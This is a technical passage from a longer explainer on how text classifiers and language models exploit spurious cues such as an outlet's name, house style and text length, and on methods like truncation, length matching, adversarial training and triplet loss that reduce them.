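AUC is the best column for distinguishing a decline in the classifiers' ability to tell fake articles from real ones from the effect of changed class proportions. The linear classifier ranked a random fake article below a random real one 0.05% of the time on the random split and 1.3% of the time on the new categories. DistilBERT did so 3.5% of the time on the new categories. Both classifiers therefore got worse, DistilBERT more so, but both still performed far better than chance. Average precision fell further, by 5.2 points for the linear classifier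 and 12.9 for DistilBERT, but partly because the class proportions changed.

DistilBERT's F1 of 0.2592 is mostly due to its classification threshold, at which it caught 99.9% of the fake articles but also flagged about 77% of the real ones. The best possible threshold would have raised its F1 to 0.8023, but a developer would need labelled articles from the new categories to find it. DistilBERT's average precision was below the linear classifier's in all five training runs, with a mean of 0.861 and a best of 0.9232.

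Verma concludes that DistilBERT fitted the publishers' signatures more closely than the linear classifier did, and that this hurt its performance when those signatures stopped being predictive. The design of the test makes this doubtful. The real articles in the training and test categories came from the same agency, so a classifier that had learned only the agency's house style should have recognised the real test articles. But DistilBERT's real training articles were all political news, while the real test articles were all world news. Its errors suggest that it had learned the agency's political coverage in particular, so topic is at least as likely as source to have caused them.

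Verma also tested the three classifiers on LIAR, a set of 1,267 short political statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. AUC was 0.540 for logistic regression, 0.562 for the best linear classifier and 0.569 for DistilBERT, all close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. All three were less accurate than labelling every statement "real", which would have given 56.35% accuracy.

These scores show that training on ISOT does not produce a general ability to detect falsehood. They are weaker evidence about source cues, because LIAR differs from ISOT in much more than its sources. LIAR's statements are single claims averaging 18 words, while ISOT's news articles average 415. A classifier that had learned real differences in how fake articles are argued might also fail on a single sentence. Verma notes that isolating the effect of source would require a test on full articles from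 other publishers.

### The cost of removing too much: 20 Newsgroups

The problem is much older than ISOT. It also occurs in 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of about 18,000 discussion-group posts from 20 groups, where a classifier relied on the header word "Posting". The task is to identify each post's group, ideally from its topic. An older scikit-learn documentation page, *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, lists the most informative words for four of the groups. They include "keith", "livesey" and "caltech" for atheism, and "henry", "toronto" and "alaska" for space.

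Scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features* explains that "Caltech" was informative because one frequent poster had a Caltech e-mail address. Replies that quoted this poster repeated the address, so it also appeared in posts by people with no connection to Caltech. Headers also showed whether a sender belonged to a university, and the word "article" was a cue because it appeared in the line that introduced a quotation.

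scikit-learn's *Real world datasets* gives scores for a naive Bayes classifier, a simple word-count model, on four groups, with and without the library's option to strip headers, signatures and quotations. Its macro-F1 was 0.882 on the original posts. It fell to 0.773 when the developers stripped the test posts only, and to 0.770 when they stripped the training posts as well. Retraining on stripped text thus recovered nothing, although the classifier could no longer waste any of its weights on names and addresses. The test posts were all written later than the training posts. As with ISOT, a split by date did not expose the cue, since many of the same people were still posting.

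Some of the 11 lost points came from removing legitimate evidence rather than shortcuts. The loading code (available as Debian's *twenty_newsgroups.py*) treats everything before the first blank line as the header, including the subject line, which usually summarizes the post well. A quotation often contains the argument that the new post answers, so removing it can leave a reply such as "I disagree" with no topic. The stripped score is more realistic than 0.882, as the documentation says, but a filter that kept the subject line and removed only names and addresses would give a fairer comparison.

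The filter also doesn't remove every marker. It finds quotations partly through phrases such as "wrote:" and "said:", so it can miss those introduced in another way. The documentation describes the filtering as "far from perfect". Still, after filtering, the strongest words for atheism changed from "keith", "god", "atheists", "people" and "caltech" to "don", "people", "say", "religion" and "post". The names are gone, but most of the new words have little to do with atheism.

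### Language models already know the outlets

Developers increasingly classify texts by describing the categories to a language model in a prompt, without training it on labelled examples. An outlet's name in the prompt can still affect the answer, because the model's original training data contained a great deal of text about well-known outlets. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) deliberately used this knowledge by giving several models only an outlet's name and asking for its political bias and factual reliability. The same prompt can serve as a cue-only baseline for a language model.

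An outlet's name can also override an article's content. Haroon, Wojcieszak and Chhabra (2025), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, had GPT-4o and two smaller models label news articles and videos as liberal, neutral or conservative, with and without the source. Adding the source sometimes moved the label towards the outlet's leaning. This is a particular problem for neutral and non-political items, whose content offers little evidence to counter the name.

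Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, separated the effect of an outlet's name from the effect of the article's text. They took 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that collects left, centre and right coverage of the same event, and asked twelve language models to choose one of the three articles. They hid the sources, showed them, or swapped them between articles. Swapping the names noticeably changed the models' choices, and the models chose right-leaning articles more often when these carried the name of a left or centre outlet. Instructing the models not to favour any source had little effect, and in some cases increased their preference for left and centre articles.

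Choosing an article is a different task from labelling one, and the twelve models were all small ones released in 2024 and 2025. The larger of these models had stronger preferences, however, so there is little reason to expect newer and larger models to be free of them. A removal list also needs every form of an outlet's name, because a handle or web address left in the text can have much the same effect as the name. For most outlets in the study, the different forms produced similar rankings. An exception was Associated Press Fact Check, which GPT-4.1-Nano preferred in 80% of comparisons when the prompt gave its name but in only 53% when it gave its handle on X.

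Descriptions of an author can matter as much as an outlet's name. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, one without a source and nine with a stated source, producing 192,000 ratings. Without a source, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of models. When the prompt attributed the statements to "a person from China", agreement fell in all four models. It fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, by about 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics. In one case, DeepSeek rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China".

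Germani and Spitale call this an anti-Chinese bias. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) suggests instead that the models respond to whether a position fits its stated source. DeepSeek's explanation of the 0% rating, that a Chinese person would be expected to hold the opposite view, supports this. So does the result on the war in Gaza, where DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to a Chinese person. But international politics, which covers only three of the 24 topics, accounts for about half of DeepSeek's overall drop. A smaller drop remains on the other topics, where a mismatch between author and opinion is less obvious. Either explanation is a reason for a developer who wants a judgement of the text to leave the author out of the prompt.

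Deleting words from the text is not enough when the model works from an image of the page. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) studied vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They made screenshots of six neutral articles and changed only the newspaper's name at the top. They measured the log-odds of "yes" to a question about credibility, which is the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". For the model they studied most closely, the average ranged from +6.32 for the *New York Times* to −4.59 for the *National Enquirer*. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, the probability of "yes" falls from 99.8% to 1%. Showing only a logo without the name, or only a web domain, also shifted the log-odds.

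The order of the outlets closely matched the ratings of the monitoring organisation Media Bias/Fact Check, with a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 means an identical order. With only eight outlets, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00. The bigger weakness is the question, which was whether the page was "a credible, trustworthy news source". Relying on the outlet's reputation is a correct way to answer that. Liao and Cao also paired reputable names with badly sourced articles, and found that the name had about 1.8 times as much influence as the content. That comparison is more relevant to classification, but asking about the article itself would have been a fairer test of whether the name overrides the evidence.

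Liao and Cao found that an instruction in the prompt considerably reduced the name's influence, but Khan and colleagues found that an instruction did little. Removing the name is therefore safer than relying on an instruction. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* recommends running the same prompt with and without the source to see whether the answer changes. If it does, the name is affecting the result, but even if it doesn't, the model may still recognise the outlet from its style or have seen the article during training. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the models already favoured left and centre articles with the sources hidden, and the experiment can't show whether they were responding to the content or to outlets they recognised.

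## Truncating, trimming and rebalancing texts to remove length cues

Developers can only make length less informative about the label, because they can't delete it from a text as they can an outlet's name. Most methods do this by changing the training texts. Truncation shortens texts that exceed a maximum length. Trimming to the shared range discards texts whose length occurs in only one class. Matching selects texts so that both classes have similar numbers at every length. Augmentation adds words to short texts and removes them from long ones.

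### How a model reads length

The vector an encoder computes for a text depends on how many words the text has, even though the encoder isn't given the word count. The simplest case is a sentence vector made by averaging word vectors. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) trained a classifier to sort sentences into eight length bands using only these averages. It was right 45% to 65% of the time, depending on the size of the vectors, compared with 20.1% for always choosing the most common band. Accuracy fell only slightly when they replaced every word with a random one, so the classifier wasn't relying on words that are typical of long sentences.

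Adi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the vector's magnitude. Word vectors point in many directions and partly cancel out when averaged. If their values varied independently around zero, the average of n of them would have a magnitude proportional to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of words would halve it.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, derive a similar result for whole texts. Take k sentence vectors of magnitude 1, and let C be their average cosine distance, which is 0 for two vectors pointing the same way and 1 for two at right angles. The magnitude of their average is

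√(1 − C(k − 1)/k).

With C at 0.4, this gives 0.89 for two sentences and 0.80 for ten. With C at 0, the result is 1 at any length. Gao and colleagues conclude that variety within a text affects its vector more than length does. But longer texts are usually more varied, so a classifier can still tell them apart from short ones.

Text length affects a vector's direction as well as its magnitude, so scaling every vector to the same magnitude doesn't remove the length cue. Liu and Shu (2026) scaled their vectors this way in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*. They cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments, all at least 150 words long, to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, and computed the average cosine similarity between comments at each length. With the encoder DeBERTa, the average rose steadily from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, and with BGE it went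 from 0.452 to 0.612. With mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no steady trend, so the effect of length depends heavily on the encoder.

The effect of length was large enough to produce a false finding. An earlier study by Liu had reported that conservative users' comments on Reddit became more alike after late 2022, while liberal users' comments changed much less. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, and this reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups. They then tried to remove the effect of length by subtracting the collection's average vector, but similarity still varied with length, from 0.337 at ten words to 0.026 at forty and 0.321 at 150. Comparing comments only within bands of similar length worked better, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. They did not train a classifier to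 detect length, but the result suggests that controlling the lengths of the texts is safer than correcting the vectors afterwards.

### What a classifier learns when the classes differ in length

Baillargeon and Lamontagne tested whether a classifier would use length even when the content was easy to classify. They used Yelp reviews labelled positive or negative, which RoBERTa classified with 97.6% accuracy after ordinary training. They then kept only the positive training reviews below 127 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the negative ones above 127. They divided the test reviews into those that followed this pattern and those that reversed it (long positive reviews and short negative ones).

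RoBERTa, retrained on the altered reviews, classified 100% of the first group correctly and 0% of the second. It scored 56% on the ordinary test set, which contains both groups. This is the share of test reviews that followed the pattern, so the classifier had made almost no use of the reviews' content. The results were nearly the same for Amazon reviews, and for a larger RoBERTa and two other encoders on the Yelp reviews.

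They then varied how much the two classes overlapped in length. The table shows percentage accuracy on the Yelp reviews. The last two columns give the ordinary test score after trimming and after augmentation.

| Overlap in training | Test follows pattern | Test reverses pattern | Ordinary test | After trimming | After augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99 | 89 | 94.4 | 98.1 | 86.6 |
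| 50% | 99 | 43 | 74.6 | 97.8 | 73.9 |
| 25% | 100 | 19 | 64.5 | 97.5 | 79.1 |
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 56.0 | no texts left | 69.0 |

The first column shows the scores a developer would see with a random split. They are slightly higher than the 98% that RoBERTa reached on such reviews after ordinary training, so the shortcut would look like a small improvement. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference between 74.6% and 73.9% could easily be chance, but the large differences are still convincing.

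Baillargeon and Lamontagne also trained parts of RoBERTa separately to find out where it learns length. When they trained only the final classification layer, accuracy was 98% on texts that followed the pattern and 51% on those that reversed it. The encoder's vectors therefore contained usable length information before any training on this task. When they trained only the encoder layers, accuracy was 100% on texts that followed the pattern and 0% on those that reversed it.

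### Dropping texts outside the shared range

At 50% overlap, the positive training reviews had up to 230 tokens and the negative ones had 90 or more. Trimming discarded all reviews outside the range of 90 to 230 tokens, and accuracy on the ordinary test rose from 74.6% to 97.8%. That test also contained much shorter and much longer reviews, so the classifier worked on lengths that were absent from its training data. At 25% overlap, trimming to a range of only 100 to 150 tokens still gave 97.5% accuracy.

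Trimming is unlikely to work as well on most real collections. Positive and negative Yelp reviews have similar lengths, and Baillargeon and Lamontagne created the difference by deleting reviews, so lengths inside the shared range were still distributed in much the same way for both classes. In a news collection, real and fake articles could both run from 20 to 200 words, with most of the real ones at about 30 words and most of the fake ones at about 150. Trimming would discard nothing, because every article is inside the shared range, and length would predict the label as well as before. Yelp also has about half a million reviews, and a smaller collection might not have enough texts left after trimming.

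### Matching lengths across classes

Matching helps when human and machine texts cover the same range of lengths but are distributed differently within it. *Detecting the Machine* paired each human answer with a machine-written answer whose word count was within 20% of the human answer's. For HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers, the matched training and test sets together have only about 1% fewer texts than the original collection. However, length would still be a cue if the machine answer were 15% longer in most pairs. Training a classifier on only the lengths of the matched texts would reveal this, because its accuracy would be above 50%.

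*Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) describes a stricter method that cuts both texts in a pair to the token count of the shorter one. Only the longer text loses its ending, so if that text is usually the machine's, a classifier can learn to identify machine text by sentences that break off halfway. Cutting both texts back to their last complete sentence avoids this, but brings back small differences in length.

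*Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Ozaman, 2026), a study of detectors for machine-written Kazakh, shows how a length cue can survive an apparently reassuring test. In its data, 18.5% of the machine passages had fewer than 120 words, compared with 0.5% of the human ones. A detector based on mDeBERTa, a multilingual version of DeBERTa, had an AUC of 0.998 both on all passages and on those of 120 to 220 words, so it didn't need length to separate the classes. But at its default threshold, it wrongly flagged 24.4% of human passages cut to 50 words, compared with 7.6% of full-length ones. Ozaman attributes this partly to the short machine passages in training. Another reason may be that 50 words provide less evidence.

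To counter the length cue, Ozaman matched lengths in training and set separate thresholds for texts of 50 to 99 words, 100 to 109 words, and 110 or more. Separate thresholds can keep the cue from producing more false accusations against people who write short texts, though they don't remove it from the model. The finished detector, which included several other changes, flagged 0.9% of human passages and caught 85.2% of passages from the generators in its training data. Ozaman chose its settings after seeing test results, so these figures are probably optimistic.

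A developer who can't match the texts by length can still check whether a classifier works among texts of similar length. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, distinguished human from machine-written texts with 91.74% accuracy using 14 measurements of style. Removing the word and sentence counts lowered this only to 90.98%. This is weak evidence that length didn't matter, because one of the remaining measurements was lexical diversity, the share of a text's words that are distinct, which usually falls as a text gets longer. More convincingly, they also sorted the texts into four length bands and trained a separate classifier for each. These classifiers scored between 90.22% and 95.27%. The highest score came from the band with the longest texts, which has no upper limit, so length may have contributed there.

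### Lengthening and shortening texts artificially

Augmentation keeps all the texts, so it is attractive when the classes barely overlap in length. Baillargeon and Lamontagne lengthened texts from the short class by inserting blanks at random, on average 15 for every 100 tokens, and having RoBERTa fill them in. They shortened texts from the long class by replacing pairs of neighbouring words with a single blank, which RoBERTa also filled in. On Amazon reviews, this raised accuracy by 3 to 10 points at every level of overlap. On Yelp, it helped when the overlap was 25% or less, made no difference at 50%, and lowered accuracy by 8 points at 80%.

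The gains were modest partly because the edits were small. On Yelp, for example, they raised the overlap only from 50% to 62%, so much of the length cue remained. The edits may also have created a new cue, because they added words only to the short class and merged pairs of words only in the long class. Lengthening and shortening some texts from both classes would be safer, for the same reason that developers should run every cleaning rule on both.

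Artificial edits can also change much more than length. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested a detector of machine-written Russian on edited texts. Lengthening the texts by 25% changed 109 of 464 decisions, all to "human", while shortening them by 24% changed only 4. The researchers first attributed this to length but withdrew that explanation. They found that lengthening had increased the variation in similarity between neighbouring sentences by 7.86 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for shortening. The imbalance in decisions alone might have been due to the texts being closer to the threshold on one side, but the similarity measurement shows that lengthening changed more than the word count.

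Developers can also leave the texts as they are and change the training method. One option is invariant risk minimisation, which penalises a model for relying on cues whose link to the label varies between parts of the data. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* tested this method on cues such as inserted words and actors' names.

### Choosing a common cut-off

Truncation removes a length cue only if nearly all texts in both classes reach the cut-off. In the invented example below, a collection has 500 real and 500 fake articles, and the fake ones are mostly longer. The third column of figures gives the accuracy of a rule that labels an article "fake" if it reaches a certain length and "real" otherwise. The rule uses whichever of the table's lengths, up to the cut-off, gives the highest accuracy. The last column shows how many articles remain if the developer discards those shorter than the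 cut-off and then makes the classes equal in size.

| Cut-off in words | Real articles that reach it | Fake articles that reach it | Accuracy from length after the cut | Articles left without shorter ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 450 | 490 | 54% | 900 |
| 35 | 250 | 470 | 72% | 500 |
| 50 | 100 | 450 | 85% | 200 |
| 100 | 10 | 250 | 85% | 20 |

With a cut-off of 50 words, 400 real articles end before it and 450 fake ones reach it, so length alone still classifies 850 of the 1,000 correctly. Cutting at 20 words reduces this to 540. If the developer also discards the 60 articles with fewer than 20 words, the remaining articles are all 20 words long, and length no longer helps separate real from fake.

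A cut-off of 20 words may leave too little text to judge an article, while a cut-off of 35 words leaves more text but only 500 articles. The developer can train a classifier on equal-length texts at each cut-off and compare their scores on a validation set. The developer should count length in the model's own tokens and apply the same cut-off when the classifier is in use. Some texts will then be shorter than the cut-off, and the classifier needs a separate test on these because it wasn't trained on any.

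### The 50-word limit in the Urdu study

Haroon limited every article to 50 words, before both training and testing, in the Urdu corpus where fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. This lowered the F1 of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, from 0.929 to 0.922. Haroon concludes that length had inflated the original score only slightly.

The experiment doesn't support this conclusion, because the 50-word limit leaves a length difference in place. The average real article is well under 50 words, while any fake article over the limit is cut to exactly 50. The classifier does nearly as well on the first 50 words as on the full text, but it can still use the remaining length difference, so the experiment doesn't measure how well it would do without the length cue.

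It is also unclear how strong the original length cue was. The median article in the corpus has 39 tokens and the mean is 96, so some very long articles raise the average. If most of these are fake, the typical fake article could be much shorter than 117 words, and length would identify only a minority of fake articles. A length-only baseline would have settled this, but Haroon did not report one.

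Haroon's main evidence for the length shortcut comes from testing the classifier on a second Urdu corpus, where both classes average 160 to 170 words. It labelled 13,350 of the 13,388 articles fake, although about half were real. Haroon reports a macro-F1 of 0.005 for this test, which can't be right. The reported accuracy of 0.501 implies that about 17 of the 38 articles labelled real were in fact real. F1 is twice the number of correct predictions for a class, divided by the sum of its predicted and actual counts:

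- real: 2 × 17 / (38 + 6,677) = 0.005
- fake: 2 × 6,690 / (13,350 + 6,711) = 0.667

The published figure is the F1 for real articles alone. The macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for both classes, is 0.336. The classifier was still useless on the second corpus, but any two-class classifier that nearly always gives the same answer gets a macro-F1 of about one third on a balanced test.

Length could explain why that answer was "fake", since every article in the second corpus was about as long as a long fake article in the first. But the two corpora also differ in topics and publishers. Haroon found almost the same failure after training on WELFake, an English collection, and testing on ISOT. WELFake's real articles average 679 words and its fake ones 893, but the classifier used only the first 256 tokens, and most articles in both classes were probably at least that long, so length can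 hardly have caused this failure. Haroon also describes a third failure, on sarcasm, but gives a score for that experiment in one place and says in another that a technical error prevented it.

Training on the second Urdu corpus and testing on the first gave a much better F1 of 0.771. This fits the length explanation, because the classifier could not have learned a length shortcut from classes of equal length. However, the result comes from only one pair of corpora. A more direct test would be to run the classifier trained on 50-word articles on the second corpus, with those articles also cut to 50 words. If length caused the failure, most of it should disappear.

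### What truncation costs when the evidence comes late

How much truncation hurts a classifier depends on where in the text the evidence is. For some tasks, the opening is enough. *Beyond Token Limits* (2025) trained Longformer, an encoder for long texts, to identify the policy topic of documents and found no significant difference between cutting them at 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. But signs of machine writing accumulate over a whole text. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) cut essays of about 300 words to as few as 50, and every detector got worse as the essays got shorter.

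For misinformation the evidence is less clear. Shehnaj and Razzaq (2026), in *Input-Length Effects on Transformer-based Misinformation Detection*, combined four English collections and compared encoders limited to 512 tokens with ones that take up to 4,096. For the 512-token encoders, they cut longer articles to their first and last 256 tokens. On articles of more than 387 tokens, RoBERTa, which was limited to 512, had a macro-F1 of 0.983, while the long-text encoders Longformer and BigBird had 0.979 and 0.841. These scores don't support the paper's conclusion that long-text encoders do better on long articles because the evidence in them is scattered.

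The researchers also report that scores rise with length, and that RoBERTa scored only 0.840 on texts of up to 145 tokens. But the length groups contain different material. Before balancing, about a fifth of the short texts were single-sentence political claims from LIAR, while two thirds of the long ones came from WELFake. They also left web addresses and site names in the texts, and words such as "factbox" and "flickr" were among the strongest cues. RoBERTa may therefore have done well on shortened articles because the source was still recognisable. To measure how much truncation lowers scores, they would have had to test one model on the same long articles with different amounts removed.

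Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, placed short texts with known labels at chosen points in 1,800-token documents, surrounded by irrelevant sentences. The classifier, Laya, uses at most 512 tokens, including the question and answer options, and discards the rest without warning. As expected, when the evidence was entirely past the cut-off, accuracy was about the same as guessing (26.4% versus 27.0%). But Laya's average confidence was 0.57 whether the evidence was inside or outside the part it processed, so developers can't use low confidence to find texts whose evidence has been cut off.

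Raising the input limit to 2,048 tokens improved accuracy by only 6.2 points, because irrelevant text before the evidence also caused errors. Accuracy was 60.5% with the evidence at the start and 38.4% with 100 tokens of filler in front of it. With the longer limit, accuracy rose 21.6 points for a version of Laya that Khan and T had trained on long documents. These documents were artificial and the study covers only one model, so the exact losses may not apply elsewhere.

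Khan and T got a larger gain from the original model, 11.9 points, by running it on overlapping sections of 312 tokens, though this took six to eleven runs per document. This method can bring back a length effect if the developer flags a text whenever any of its sections scores above the threshold. If each section has a 1% false-alarm rate and errors are independent, a harmless text with ten sections has an almost 10% chance of being flagged. The threshold therefore has to rise with the number of sections. Simple truncation avoids this problem, but in a safety filter it would let a user hide harmful content behind a long harmless opening.

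## Training a classifier to ignore the source or another cue

House style is spread too widely through a text to delete, but developers can change the training so that the classifier benefits less from using it. They can penalise the encoder when the source can be predicted from its output, teach it which articles to treat as similar, or give more weight to texts in which a cue is misleading. All of these methods need some texts in which the cue and the label disagree.

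### Adversarial training and gradient reversal

Adversarial training adds a source predictor, a small network trained to identify the outlet from the encoder's output. The encoder is trained to make the label predictor more accurate and the source predictor less accurate. The method comes from domain adaptation, which aims to make a classifier trained on one kind of data work on another. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) describes gradient reversal, the technique that makes adversarial training easy to implement.

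Call the label loss Y and the source loss S. The objective is

E = Y − λS,

where λ sets how much hiding the source matters compared with predicting the label. The encoder and the label predictor adjust their weights to lower E. Because S has a minus sign, the encoder can lower E by increasing the source predictor's loss. The source predictor has to work against it and lower S. If it also tried to lower E, it would simply learn to give wrong answers, and the encoder would have no reason to remove anything.

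Let e, p and q be the weights of the encoder, label predictor and source predictor, and let μ be the size of each training step. The updates are

- e ← e − μ(∂Y/∂e − λ ∂S/∂e)
- p ← p − μ ∂Y/∂p
- q ← q − μ ∂S/∂q

Only the minus sign before λ differs from ordinary training on two tasks. A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the source predictor produces it, as follows:

1. The encoder turns an article into a vector.
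2. The label predictor estimates the article's leaning from this vector. The reversal layer passes the same vector, unchanged, to the source predictor, which estimates the outlet.
3. The training program computes both losses and works backwards to find how each weight affected them.
4. Both predictors update their weights in the usual way, so each improves at its own task.
5. The reversal layer multiplies the source gradient by −λ on its way back to the encoder, which adds it to the label gradient and updates its weights.

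Suppose raising one encoder weight lowers the label loss at a rate of 0.2 and the source loss at a rate of 0.5. With λ at 0.7, the combined gradient is −0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.15, so training lowers the weight even though this makes label predictions worse. With λ at 0.3, the gradient is −0.05, so training raises the weight. A larger λ therefore removes more features that are useful but reveal the source.

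The two goals conflict when outlets have consistent leanings. If each outlet's articles all have the same label, the outlet determines the label, so the encoder's output can't contain more information about the label than about the outlet. Removing all information about the outlet would also remove all information about the label, so adversarial training can only find a compromise between the two goals.

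Early results on text were modest. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) trained classifiers on reviews of one type of product and tested them on reviews of another. Across twelve pairs of product types, average accuracy was 76.3% with adversarial training and 76.1% without it.

### Triplet loss

A triplet loss compares articles directly, without a source predictor. Each training example has three articles: an anchor, a positive with the same leaning from a different outlet, and a negative with a different leaning from the anchor's own outlet. If a, p and n are their vectors, the loss is

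max(D(a, p) − D(a, n) + ε, 0),

where D is the distance between two vectors and ε is a margin. Suppose the anchor is a left-leaning article and the encoder relies on house style. The right-leaning article from the same outlet might be at a distance of 0.4 and the left-leaning one from another outlet at 1.0. With a margin of 0.5, the loss is 1.1. It reaches zero only when the negative is at least 0.5 further away than the positive. Recognising the outlet doesn't help, because it brings the anchor closer to the negative.

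Baly and colleagues trained an encoder on 35,017 such triplets. The three articles in each triplet covered the same topic, so topic differences had little effect on the distances. They then added a classification layer and trained the whole network on the labels as usual.

The method depends on a small number of articles, the 1,080 whose labels differ from their outlet's. Every triplet must include at least one of them, because it contains two articles from the same outlet with different leanings, and both can't match the outlet's label. On average, each of the 1,080 would have to appear in at least 32 triplets. If the labels had been copied from the outlets, there would have been no triplets.

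### The 2020 test on unseen outlets

Baly and colleagues tested both methods on their collection of articles on 109 topics from 73 outlets. They had removed the names of outlets and authors, but BERT could still identify an article's outlet with 80.12% accuracy, compared with 10.21% for always choosing the most common outlet.

The test set had 100 articles from each of 12 outlets. For the test on unseen outlets, the researchers trained the classifiers on 46 other outlets and used the remaining 15 to choose settings. For the random split, they added 5,470 other articles from the 12 test outlets to the training and validation data. The test articles were the same in both cases, so a difference in score can't come from harder topics or changed class proportions in the test set. The table also includes an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a text one word at a time.

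| Training method and outlets | LSTM accuracy | BERT accuracy | BERT macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 41.67 | 41.67 | 19.61 |
| Ordinary, random split | 66.17 | 79.83 | 80.19 |
| Ordinary, unseen outlets | 32.30 | 36.75 | 35.53 |
| Adversarial, unseen outlets | 40.57 | 46.22 | 43.87 |
| Triplet loss, unseen outlets | 46.42 | 51.41 | 48.26 |

BERT's accuracy fell by 43 points on unseen outlets. That left it only slightly above the 33% expected from guessing among three labels at random, and below the accuracy of always choosing the most common label. Adversarial training, with λ at 0.7, recovered 9 of the lost points, and triplet loss recovered about 15. Even with triplet loss, BERT misclassified almost half of the articles.

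They trained each model only once and tested them on only twelve outlets. If the correlation between errors within an outlet is 0.5, as in the earlier example, the 1,200 test articles give about as much information as 24 independent ones, and each accuracy has a standard error of about 10 points. Comparisons between methods are more reliable than this suggests, because they tested every method on the same outlets and the methods rank in the same order with the LSTM. Adversarial training and triplet loss probably both help, but the 5-point advantage of triplet loss is less certain.

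### When the source is legitimate evidence

Baly and colleagues also tried the opposite, giving the classifier information about the outlet. They collected the Twitter profiles of up to 1,000 followers of each outlet, turned the profile texts into vectors, and added the average to the article's vector. The classifier could use this information for new outlets too, since it didn't have to recognise them.

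The followers' profiles alone gave 62.69% accuracy on the unseen outlets, more than any classifier had achieved from the articles. Adding the ordinary BERT's article vectors raised this only to 63.12%, but adding those from the triplet-trained BERT raised it to 72.00%. Replacing the profiles with the outlet's Wikipedia page lowered the triplet-trained BERT's accuracy to 49.75%, slightly less than with the article alone.

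If the aim is to guess an article's leaning as accurately as possible, there is no good reason to ignore the outlet. Suppose that 97% of an outlet's articles lean left and the rest lean right. Before reading one of them, the odds that it leans left are about 32 to 1. Its text would have to be more than 32 times as likely to appear in a right-leaning article as in a left-leaning one before a right lean became the better guess.

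By the same argument, a text classifier may add little. On this collection, looking up the outlet's known rating would be far more accurate than the best classifier. A classifier is mainly useful for outlets without a rating and for articles that differ from their outlet's usual leaning. Using the outlet as evidence makes these atypical articles harder to find, because the text has to outweigh the outlet's record.

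For some purposes, a classifier should ignore the outlet. A researcher who wants to know whether a newspaper has moved to the right can't use a classifier that assumes the newspaper's old leaning. A platform that penalises unreliable articles would treat an accurate report unfairly if it judged the report by its publisher. Wang and colleagues withheld the outlet's name from GPT in their initial experiments, and from their human participants, so that both would focus on the content.

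When the outlet is useful evidence, developers should supply it as a separate input and train the text encoder to ignore it. They can then remove that input to see how much it affects a decision. If the encoder also recognises the outlet from its house style, the classifier may count the same evidence twice.

### Labels copied from outlets

Source-level labels are still in use. *Ideology Prediction of German Political Texts* (2026) used about 10 million articles from 33 newspapers. The articles' own leanings were unknown, so the researchers mainly used newspaper ratings from a survey of 1,148 people.

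Chun, Choi and Kwon (2025), in *Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics*, studied how such labels affect classifiers, using 27,327 of the articles that Baly and colleagues collected. They describe the labels as copies of the outlets' ratings, whereas Baly and colleagues say that the website AllSides rated the articles individually. Both papers describe much the same rating process, including blind surveys and editorial reviews, but the first applies it to outlets and the second to articles. The 1,080 labels that differ from their outlets' ratings show that not every label is a copy, but many of the matching labels could be, which would make the 97% agreement weaker evidence about the articles themselves.

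To find source cues, Chun and colleagues trained a network to identify an article's outlet. They repeatedly removed the sentence that most influenced the network, until it gave the correct outlet a probability below 10%. The cues included a line about unsubscribing in *Politico* articles, double dashes in Fox News articles and "Mr." in the *New York Times* and *Washington Times*.

They then trained six classifiers to predict political leaning, froze them, and trained only a new final layer to predict the outlet. The new layers were right 54% to 78% of the time. RoBERTa was the most accurate on both leaning (87%) and outlet (78%).

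This shows that the classifiers' vectors contained information about the outlet, but not that this information affected their predictions. Chun and colleagues tested that by adding a sentence typical of one outlet to the start of articles from outlets with a different leaning. BERT changed its prediction 62% of the time on average, and RoBERTa 57%. These averages overstate the effect of a typical cue because they include only the most effective half of the standard sentences and the most effective 5% of the examples of house style.

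Adversarial training made the classifier less sensitive to most outlets' cues, but house-style examples from the three centre outlets still changed its prediction 79% to 91% of the time. Chun and colleagues therefore added a sentence selector, which passes 40% of an article's sentences to the leaning predictor. Reversed gradients train the selector to avoid sentences that reveal the outlet. The source predictor doesn't get the 40% of sentences that reveal the outlet most clearly, so it has to use subtler cues. With the selector, added sentences changed only 2% to 18% of predictions, depending on the outlet and type of cue.

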